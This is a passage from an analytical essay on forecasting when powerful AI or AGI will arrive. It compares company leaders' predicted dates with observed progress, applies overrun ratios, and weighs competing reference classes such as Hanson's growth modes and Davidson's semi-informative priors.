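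To see what Anthropic's forecast required, he compressed the schedule of the *AI 2027* scenario so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. The speed-ups below are for engineers at the leading company, and the task lengths are the time a capable human engineer would need.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | One day |
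| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5× | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering | |

The existing trend was much slower. METR's measurements suggested that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt guessed that inside an AI company, where work is messier than METR's tests, AI could do tasks only about half as long at the same success rates. He therefore expected AI in December 2026 to match the table's row for March.

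Greenblatt considered several reasons progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development before it fully automated engineering, but he estimated that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. The trend might also steepen by itself, but it would have to do so very soon, within the next two doublings of task length. A breakthrough could also help, but he thought that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happened only about once a decade. That implies a chance of about 14% in any 18 months (1 − e^−0.15), and even one of those breakthroughs might not be enough.

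Greenblatt had more sympathy for people who distrusted METR's trend itself. AI could barely do independent software work in early 2024 and was fairly good at it by late 2025, so they thought another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering. Greenblatt accepted that the trend had a short history, which made him less certain. But he also saw reasons for further delay. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating a decent professional to beating the best one, and powerful AI might arrive one to four years after automated engineering.

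So far, progress seems to have fallen between the two schedules. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours. By Greenblatt's rule of halving, that corresponds to one working day inside a company, which is the level needed in March to stay on the schedule for powerful AI. METR said the model was near the upper limit of what it could measure, so the 16-hour figure is imprecise. AI passed three hours at 80% reliability in April 2026, which took about six months, compared with about 14 on Greenblatt's trend.

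The later milestones fit Anthropic's forecast less well. The schedule required AI to handle two-week tasks by June 2026, but that month Anthropic expected AI to become able to handle tasks lasting days during 2026 and tasks lasting weeks only in 2027. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude was much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

Greenblatt wrote in advance that he would raise his 6% estimate to perhaps 15% if progress by June 2026 matched the compressed schedule. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule, he would move his own dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should move its dates later. The evidence seems to fit the second case.

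Between March 2025 and June 2026, the near end of Amodei's range for powerful AI moved about eight months later, from late 2026 to about mid-2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if AI kept improving with scale for another year or two. The comparison is rough because the statements differ in strength.

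His more recent essays are about slowing AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by mid-2027, deliberate restraint may be part of the reason.

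### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman called the first goal "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He preferred the second goal to a date for AGI, a term he called "hugely overloaded", as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports. Pachocki said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt found it unclear to what extent they were predictions or ambitions.

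On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". If the deadline was the end of the month, the overrun ratio is:

28 October 2025 to 6 September 2026 = 313 days
28 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 = 337 days
313 ÷ 337 ≈ 0.93

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. In March, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had already described tasks lasting a few days, so OpenAI didn't invent this standard after seeing the result.

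The evidence for OpenAI's AI research intern is mixed. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for each workday of their own. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to AI, not how many researchers it could replace. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they probably help even more with tasks that take days. These interventions fit the definition, which allows human direction, but the word "intern" could suggest more independence than the system has.

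OpenAI may be describing its second goal more loosely. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. OpenAI now describes an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". Both descriptions could fit the same system, but a closely supervised one would be easier to build.

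### Musk's dates for AGI

Musk has been predicting superhuman AI for longer. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would come "probably next year, within two years". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said such AI might arrive by the end of that year and would arrive no later than 2027.

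His own later statements show that he missed the earlier dates. In January 2026 he still put the same achievement in the future, so he did not think it had happened in 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he still hoped that Grok 5 might achieve AGI. As of mid-September, the April 2024 forecast has an overrun ratio of at least 1.4 if it meant the end of 2025 and at least 1.2 if it meant two years. The ratio for the 2020 forecast is also at least 1.2.

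These ratios are lower than those for most of Musk's self-driving promises, but they are still rising. Someone who thinks current AI is already smarter than any person would say Musk was right or only slightly late, and he gave no test that could settle the dispute.

### Why sincere dates may still be early

Company heads have reasons to announce early dates. An investor deciding whether to pay for a data centre wants to know how soon AI will earn the money back. When OpenAI announced its March 2028 goal, it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending. Shah (2025) reported in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* that the company had also just changed its legal structure in a way that made raising capital easier. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its account of AI building itself while preparing to sell shares to the public.

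Early dates can also help companies recruit and lobby. Researchers may prefer a company that expects to make history within two years over one that expects to do so in twenty. Anthropic's boldest wording appeared in a blog post about its advice to the White House, and a government has more reason to act on advice if powerful AI is less than two years away.

A company head can sincerely believe an early date and also benefit from announcing it, so none of this proves that anyone is lying. It's difficult, though, to notice a mistake one benefits from. The incentives also don't all favour early dates. Anthropic's warnings, for example, encourage regulation of its own business. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki, who had presented the March 2028 date, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

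Even without incentives to announce early dates, the heads of AI companies can still do so because of who chooses to start these companies. Amodei recalls that he and his future Anthropic co-founders were among the first to believe that AI would keep improving with more data and computing power. People who doubted this had little reason to start a company that depended on it.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose AGI is ten years away and a large group of people estimate the date. They are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. If only the tenth with the earliest dates start companies, their average estimate will be:

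10 − 1.75 × 4 = 3 years

On average, the lowest tenth of a bell curve lies 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. In this example, the founders are sincere and the whole group is unbiased, but the dates the public hears are seven years too early. Real founders may also be better informed than the people who stayed out, which would make the effect smaller.

Loose definitions make it hard to tell when a forecast has missed. Six months after Amodei's forecast, his 90% could be read as a share of all code, of Anthropic's merged code, or of the code written by Anthropic's most enthusiastic teams. If a forecast has three independent readings, each with a 30% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. Real readings overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a speaker who chooses the reading afterwards will still seem more accurate than they were.

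### What insiders know

Insiders also have information that outsiders lack, because they test models before release and see which research projects are succeeding. But this may help them forecast only a few months ahead. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI had no complete internal system that was significantly more advanced than its public ones. If the advantage is that short, inside information would be most useful for forecasts like Amodei's, which looked three to six months ahead and, on a charitable reading, concerned his own company, yet his forecast was still wrong. OpenAI did better with its forecast of an AI intern, but it controlled the work, wrote the definition and judged the result.

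The best evidence that insiders forecast well comes from their longer forecasts. Amodei says that around 2020 he and his colleagues expected AI models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. They were right, though he is recalling his own successes. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That's accurate enough for a ten-year forecast, but Anthropic predicted powerful AI only about two years ahead, so a delay of one or two years would mean an overrun ratio of 1.5 to 2.

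Amodei's forecast for mathematics has been closer than those of most researchers. His description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and OpenAI has claimed to have solved open problems, decades before the median date of 2054 in AI Impacts' survey. The forecasts aren't quite equivalent, since the survey asked about a famous problem, but Amodei's date was far more accurate if even part of OpenAI's work holds up.

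Careful outsiders can also predict dates that are too late. Greenblatt expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level by July 2026. An outsider who discounts everything company heads predict will sometimes make a larger error than they do.

### Correcting the March 2028 goal

OpenAI's March 2028 goal is a good example of how a correction works, because it has a clear start date and a deadline still to come. The results below are not a forecast, because they depend on ratios from other kinds of work and OpenAI may not have expected to meet the goal.

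From 28 October 2025 to the end of March 2028 is about 29 months. An overrun ratio multiplies this period, while a pace ratio divides it:

| Correction | Calculation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 months | March 2028 |
| Software schedules, Jenkins and colleagues | 29 × 1.22 = 35.4 | October 2028 |
| Software cost and effort, lower average | 29 × 1.3 = 37.7 | December 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, August 2026 grade | 29 ÷ 0.75 = 38.7 | January 2029 |
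| *AI 2027*, grade for 2025 | 29 ÷ 0.65 = 44.6 | July 2029 |
| Software at one company, Little | 29 × 2.0 = 58 | August 2030 |

None of these comparisons fits very well, since the software ratios come from more routine work and the pace ratios compare a whole field with one scenario.

The intern is more relevant because the same company announced both goals on the same day. One success shouldn't cancel the correction, but it should reduce it. Kahneman and Tversky's formula can estimate by how much if we apply it to the logarithms of the ratios:

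ln(new ratio) = ln 1.3 + r × (ln 0.93 − ln 1.3)

Here r is how well a company's punctuality on one goal predicts its punctuality on the next. With r at 0.5, the new ratio is about 1.10, which gives 31.9 months. Other values give these dates:

| r | Starting from a ratio of 1.3 | Starting from a pace of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | December 2028 | July 2029 |
| 0.25 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
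| 0.5 | June 2028 | September 2028 |

Nobody has the data to calculate r, but there are reasons to keep it low. The intern works under direction on tasks defined by someone else. An automated researcher would also have to choose good problems, and OpenAI reports that its staff still set priorities and judge results. Delays may appear only when the company reaches that harder part. If an outside judge decided that the intern still needed too much help, the first goal would be an open case with a ratio of about 1.2 in early December 2026, which would hardly change the original correction.

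A deliberate slowdown should be treated separately from an estimating error. If OpenAI stopped all relevant work for six months, the December 2028 date would move to June 2029. Working at 80% of normal speed from the start of 2027 would cause the same delay, because about 14 of the 37.7 months will have passed by then and the remaining 23.6 would stretch to 29.5.

Amodei hopes that slowing down across the industry could gain "an extra year or two", which would matter more than most of the corrections in the table. The slowdowns so far have been smaller. In summer 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In the week after it restricted work on its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic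 has delayed a major training run by at least six weeks, but that smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. A pause may therefore delay the final result by less than its full length.

AI could also speed up the work. In lectures presented in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. If research ran at twice its normal speed from January 2028, the last 11.6 of the 37.7 months would take 5.8, moving the projected date from December 2028 to June 2028. An overrun ratio from ordinary software projects can't account for this speedup, because the unfinished software in those projects doesn't help programmers complete it.

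## The dispute over which past cases AI should be compared with

The corrections to OpenAI's March 2028 goal gave dates almost two years apart, although all of them used records from software projects or from a single AI scenario. For human-level AI, people have proposed comparisons with cases as different as the invention of farming and failed prophecies of the apocalypse, and the resulting forecasts range from soon to never.

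### Hanson's two records

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known advocate of the outside view on AI. He has used two records, which give different dates.

The first is the history of economic growth. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, modelled growth since 10,000 BC and concluded that the world might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about another century and a half. Ten years later he extended the series back to the first animals with brains:

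| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years (brain size) |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years (population) |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

Each mode was far faster than the one before and arrived with little warning. Hanson extrapolated that in the next mode the economy would double every one to two weeks, but the result depends on how one fits the four data points. Using today's doubling time of 15 years for industry, the three earlier speed-ups were roughly 150-fold, 270-fold and 57-fold. Another speed-up of each size would shorten the doubling time to about five, three and fourteen weeks, respectively.

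His second record is the slow progress of AI itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he estimated that AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had asked experienced researchers how far their specialities had come toward human ability in the past twenty years. If a researcher answers 5%, and the pace stays the same, the remaining 95% will take 19 × 20 = 380 years. He also thinks that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, so AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning.

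The weak point of the second argument is the percentage. A researcher who says "5%" has to imagine all the work that no one has done yet. Researchers' predicted dates for AI in mathematics suggest that the amount of work remaining is easy to misjudge.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that people trust comparisons between AI and past cases because of experiments on quite different problems. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) explains why we can predict when a student will finish their homework. We know when the student planned to finish the last several assignments and when they actually finished, and we know the same about many other students. The next assignment also resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble each other, so predicting it is like predicting the next ball from a barrel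 after seeing many balls drawn from it.

By contrast, there are only four growth modes, and the evolution of brains differs from the invention of farming at least as much as either differs from AI. Yudkowsky found Hanson's argument interesting but not convincing. He objected more strongly to the further claim that a forecaster should accept the estimate and distrust any argument about how AI works. The evidence for that claim came from the experiments on students, and a method that works for homework doesn't necessarily work for a new kind of intelligence.

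He also showed how easily people can pick a class that suits them:

- A LessWrong user called taw put belief in a coming intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in a new world, whether good or evil. The success rate of these beliefs is supposedly 0%, so the explosion never happens.
- Hanson's class is the earlier jumps in growth, so the next jump spreads through the whole economy.
- Yudkowsky's own class would contain the origin of life and the start of human design, so anyone who expects things to continue much as before will look absurdly cautious.

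Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class all along.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He regards inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. Outside views rely on surface features that have proved useful in many cases, while inside views rely on concepts about internal workings and on longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted to examine the track record of the concepts Yudkowsky relied on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred to list the underlying events without labels and ask how much people could learn about AI from them. He thought they would then learn very little from farming.

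Yudkowsky is right that a handful of dissimilar cases can't justify ignoring other evidence. In the computer-tutorial experiment, even students' own earlier assignments were a poor guide. But his limit may be too strict for some long-range questions. People have repeatedly feared that coal, oil or food would run out and end economic growth. A forecaster who ignored the details each time and expected growth to continue would usually have been right.

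His alternative also has a drawback. He would reason about causes and make only weak, qualitative predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly. In a comment on *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he complained that Hanson was "just extending the same graph on outward". But his own predictions don't include dates, so anyone who needs one has to use another method.

### When a comparison has a cause behind it

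In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier helped compile the database of AI predictions, offers a way to tell good comparisons from bad ones. He regards the outside view as ordinary induction. A forecaster could get the same correction by putting the size, budget and planned duration of many projects into a regression. He thinks an outside view is useful mainly because it reveals that a model has left something out or that people are biased.

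Once somebody understands the cause of a pattern, there is no need to argue about which past cases to compare. Armstrong's example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Schools that gain from higher test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching better. If we know why this happens, we can also tell when it won't. A shoe factory has no reason to falsify its sales to influence a central bank's interest rates, because its effect on national output is tiny.

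Armstrong rejects Hanson's growth modes because so few points could easily form a pattern by coincidence, particularly if someone selected them. He also argues that each transition already has a reasonable explanation of its own, with no sign of a common cause. He asks whether new documents about the industrial revolution would change our view of the agricultural one. One reader answered that a large enough find might, and suggested that the last three transitions could all have come from changes in how innovations spread. The reader also complained that Armstrong had repeated his conclusion without giving strong reasons for it.

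Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, similarly objects to a different growth model, arguing that two transitions can't establish a series. Ege Erdil replied that we can't assume the present growth rate will continue forever either, so any forecast of future transitions needs some model. This reply is fair, because someone who rejects the growth modes as too few and then expects 3% growth for the next century has also chosen a reference class.

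Armstrong makes an exception for comparisons that reveal human bias. These can hold across very different eras because they need only one plausible cause, a particular human bias. By this standard, a record of late software projects is a good guide to an AI developer's release dates, since the same kind of people are planning the same kind of work. It is a poor guide to how hard human-level AI is to build, because a planner's optimism doesn't affect the difficulty.

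### Several methods under one name

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the phrase itself causes some of the confusion. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists things he had heard people call an outside view. They include:

- counting how often something happened in similar cases
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting an estimate for a suspected bias
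- deferring to a survey, a market or conventional wisdom
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction

Kahneman and Tversky meant only the first of these. Kokotajlo guessed that it accounted for about 20% of uses, and he thought people were crediting the other methods with its good results. For example, someone who believes that people in AI are biased toward early dates might double their own estimate "on the outside view", even though they chose the factor by intuition and haven't looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo thinks every method on his list is sometimes appropriate, but he wants people to name the one they are using and to call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy.

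Some readers defended the term. One said that people use the methods on the "outside" list to look for patterns and those on the "inside" list to look for mechanisms, and that this difference is worth knowing even if neither kind is better. Another had found the distinction very useful and thought Kokotajlo should have told people to be more specific rather than to drop the words. Kokotajlo called that advice sensible but stood by his own.

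### How the class sets the answer

Kokotajlo cites Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, as someone who uses the phrase properly. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) estimates when AGI will arrive from little more than how long people have been trying to build it. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

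He starts with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose we know only that the sun has risen on each of the past n days. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), as if we had also seen one more day on which it rose and one on which it didn't. For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, the chance that AGI arrives next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

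Before the first trial, this gives a 50% chance of success. Laplace's rule therefore implies that when AI research began in 1956, it had an even chance of producing AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. No sensible person would have believed that of such an ambitious project. Davidson replaces the 50% with a smaller chance, 1/N. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year becomes 1 ÷ (N + n), and the chance of failing m more times in a row is:

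(N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n) × (N + n) ÷ (N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2) ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Almost everything cancels, which leaves (N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore:

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson counted 64 failures by the end of 2020 and looked 16 years ahead, to 2036. The formula matches his results, giving 16 ÷ 379 = 4.2% with N = 300 and 16 ÷ 81 = 20% with N = 2, which is Laplace's rule.

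The reference class enters through N. Davidson used four classes and treated the resulting numbers as no more than suggestive. The last column below applies the formula to the ten years after 2026, with n = 70 and m = 10:

| Basis for the first-year chance | First-year chance | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, no class | 1/2 | 12.3% |
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
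| Several such technologies at once, upper limit | 1/100 | 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society, upper limit | 1/130 | 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant of the four classes, but that class gives both 7.8% and 0.3%. He listed 11 such technologies and scientific advances, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 had succeeded, so his conservative reading, which gives the 0.3%, allows for failures missing from the list. The conjectures have the best data, but he considered them the least relevant, because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI.

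### Using several classes at once

A forecaster can use more than one reference class. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference entry on LessWrong, points to an essay on how most questions have several outside views. Davidson gives each version of his model a starting weight, then adjusts the weights by how well each version predicted the failures so far.

Suppose someone starts by giving equal weight to N = 2 and N = 300. The chance of 70 failures in a row was 1 ÷ 71, or 1.4%, if N = 2, and 299 ÷ 369, or 81%, if N = 300. After 70 failures, N = 2 therefore keeps less than 2% of the weight, and the combined chance of AGI within ten years is 2.8%, compared with 7.5% from a plain average of the two forecasts.

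This works much less well for classes that people disagree about. With N = 50 and N = 300, the weights move only from 50:50 to about 34:66. Seventy years without AGI are enough to reject Laplace's rule, but they hardly help in choosing between an optimistic and a conservative reading of the history of technology.

### Counting researchers or computing power

Far fewer people worked on AI in 1960 than do now, so calendar years may be the wrong thing to count. Davidson's second version counts a trial each time the cumulative number of researcher-years grows by 1%. If the field grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

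The effective number of researchers in the US grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson treats this as normal growth. He uses 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times the normal number of trials. We can check the result by replacing 64 past years with 160 and 16 future years with 40:

40 ÷ (300 + 160 + 39) ≈ 8%

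This agrees with Davidson's central estimate and is nearly double the 4.2% from calendar years. The additional past failures lower the estimate, but the additional future trials raise it by more.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million to either $100 million or $100 billion. The computing power used in the largest run would then grow about 2,000-fold or 2 million-fold. If one doubling of researcher-years is worth about five doublings of computing power, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

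The limited computing power of earlier decades also makes a later starting point more plausible. Davidson considers the idea that developing AGI takes at least as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, which he puts at about 10²¹ operations. By 2020 the largest run had used about 3 × 10²³, only 300 times as many. On this view, most of the failures since 1956 are not evidence about the chances of later attempts, because they had too little computing power to succeed.

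| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the three versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and got about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%.

### Objections to the model

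The most serious objection to Davidson's model is that it leaves out how good AI has become and uses only the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. With calendar years and N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026, almost entirely because less time remained. Over roughly the same period, the combined date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers moved from 2059 to 2042. Davidson acknowledged in 2021 that leaving out AI's capabilities was a weakness, and thought it made his near-term estimates too high because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. By 2026 the same omission could easily make them too low.

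This is a reason not to quote the 8% as a forecast, but it isn't a flaw in the calculation, because he presented the result as a prior, a starting estimate that other evidence should change.

The model also gives every trial the same chance of success, which is unrealistic if AGI requires several steps in order. Davidson tested versions with a series of steps. These gave a much lower chance of success at first, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does.

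A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, objects that there is no clear "first trial" and calls the model useless. The choice of starting year matters less than this suggests. If the chance of AGI in the first year is set at 1 in 300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2% if every year counts equally, but only to about 3% if years with more technological progress count for more. The commenter has a stronger case against the first-year chance, because the forecast depends on it and nobody can observe it.

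### Whether a trend is an outside view

Forecasters often extend a trend, such as the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, and call the result an outside view, though the early literature did not treat it as one. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quotes a review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that classes trend extrapolation as a method of inside forecasting. Kokotajlo includes trend extrapolation on both of his lists, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as a separate method.

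Whether extrapolating from recent AI progress is an outside view depends on what counts as a case. If each past year of progress is a case, a forecaster who expects next year to resemble the last few is using an outside view. If the whole development of AI is a single case, its trend is a detail of that case, and an outside view would require counting how many trends in other technologies continued for as long as the forecast needs. Armstrong thinks that regular trends of medium length within one technology usually have some cause, even if nobody has identified it. His example is Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which continued for decades through several changes in technology.

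A trend can point in the opposite direction from the record of late projects. Suppose AI can complete 16-hour tasks and the length doubles every four months. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away:

3.4 × 4 months ≈ 14 months

Suppose a developer promises that in 18 months it will have an AI that can do a month's work. The trend suggests about 14 months, four fewer than promised. Applying an overrun ratio of 1.3, from software projects, suggests about 23 months, five more than promised. If the task length doubled every seven months instead, the trend would give 24 months and the two methods would nearly agree.

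Both methods could be right in the first case, since the trend is about the best system from any developer and the overrun ratio is about one developer's product. The developer could deliver in month 23, nine months after a rival. The two methods conflict if the forecaster multiplies the trend's 14 months by 1.3. This assumes that progress will slow to 77% of its recent pace. A record of technology trends that slowed down would support that assumption, but a record of late payroll systems does not.

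### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

People who distrust AI developers' predicted dates sometimes argue that insiders are always too optimistic. Their opponents answer with three famous quotations from people who thought a technology was distant or impossible shortly before it arrived.

The best of the three is Wilbur Wright's. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". They flew in December 1903, about 2.3 years after the prediction, so the overrun ratio is 2.3 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.05. The speech is genuine, but Wright was recalling a remark from seven years earlier, and the number isn't reliable. In later legal testimony, he recalled predicting that people would not fly in his lifetime, and a biography that Orville authorised gives the figure as "a thousand years". In every version, he was much too pessimistic. He had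 just had a disappointing season with a glider, so the prediction may have reflected a bad mood more than a considered forecast.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to *The Times*. The newspaper was paraphrasing, and the wording differs in other reports. He gave no date, so there is no ratio to calculate. He was discussing one particular method, firing particles at atoms, and he was right that it used more energy than it released. The first nuclear reactor, which ran nine years later, used a different process, the splitting of uranium, which nobody had discovered in 1933.

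Enrico Fermi is often said to have called a nuclear chain reaction 90% certain to be impossible. The claim comes from the memoirs of the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said "ten per cent". Fermi built the first reactor less than four years later. But he had given no date, and things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single such outcome is weak evidence of bad judgement.

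Wright's case refutes "always", provided his memory was roughly right. But we can't infer from it how often insiders are too pessimistic, because people remember such quotations for how sharply they contrast with what happened next. Suppose experts say that each of a hundred technologies has an even chance of arriving within 50 years, and those odds are correct. If the chance is the same every year, about seven will arrive within the first five years. A writer who collects quotations about those seven will find seven experts who seem far too pessimistic, although the experts gave the correct odds for all hundred technologies.

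Choosing only technologies that haven't arrived gives the opposite impression, that insiders are far too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. More than seventy years later, no power station runs on fusion.

The surveys of AI researchers aren't subject to this selection. The dates researchers predicted for narrow tasks showed no clear bias in the 2016 survey and were too late in the 2022 survey, which doesn't fit either side's generalisation.

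### What would justify preferring one class

Forecasters could settle some of these disputes by checking whether the cases in a reference class share a cause with the case being forecast, how many cases there are, and whether forecasts from the class have been accurate before. No reference class does well on all three for human-level AI.

| Class | Possible shared cause | Cases | Accuracy so far |
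|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps in economic growth | Disputed | 4 | Unknown until another jump occurs |
| Ambitious technologies | A scientific field pursuing a distant goal | 11, all successes | Untested for AI |
| Software schedules | People planning and building software | Hundreds | Would have worsened five of six one-year AI forecasts |
| Recent AI trends | The same methods, developers and resources | Many benchmarks, few years | Often good over a year, unknown over decades |

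Similar causes of delay should usually count for more than a large number of cases. A thousand payroll projects can show very precisely how late payroll projects run, but not how long a problem will take if it is hard for a different reason. The number of cases matters more when the causes are similar, as with a developer's own release dates. The causes also differ between questions about AI, so the best reference class for one question may be useless for another.

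Past accuracy is the hardest consideration to dispute, but it has the least evidence behind it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Advocates of each class could help by writing down what it implies for the next two or three years. A forecaster who extends the trend in task length can be proved wrong within months. Hanson's growth modes and Davidson's calendar-year model imply almost nothing checkable before AGI arrives, so their advocates can't show until then that these models deserve more weight.
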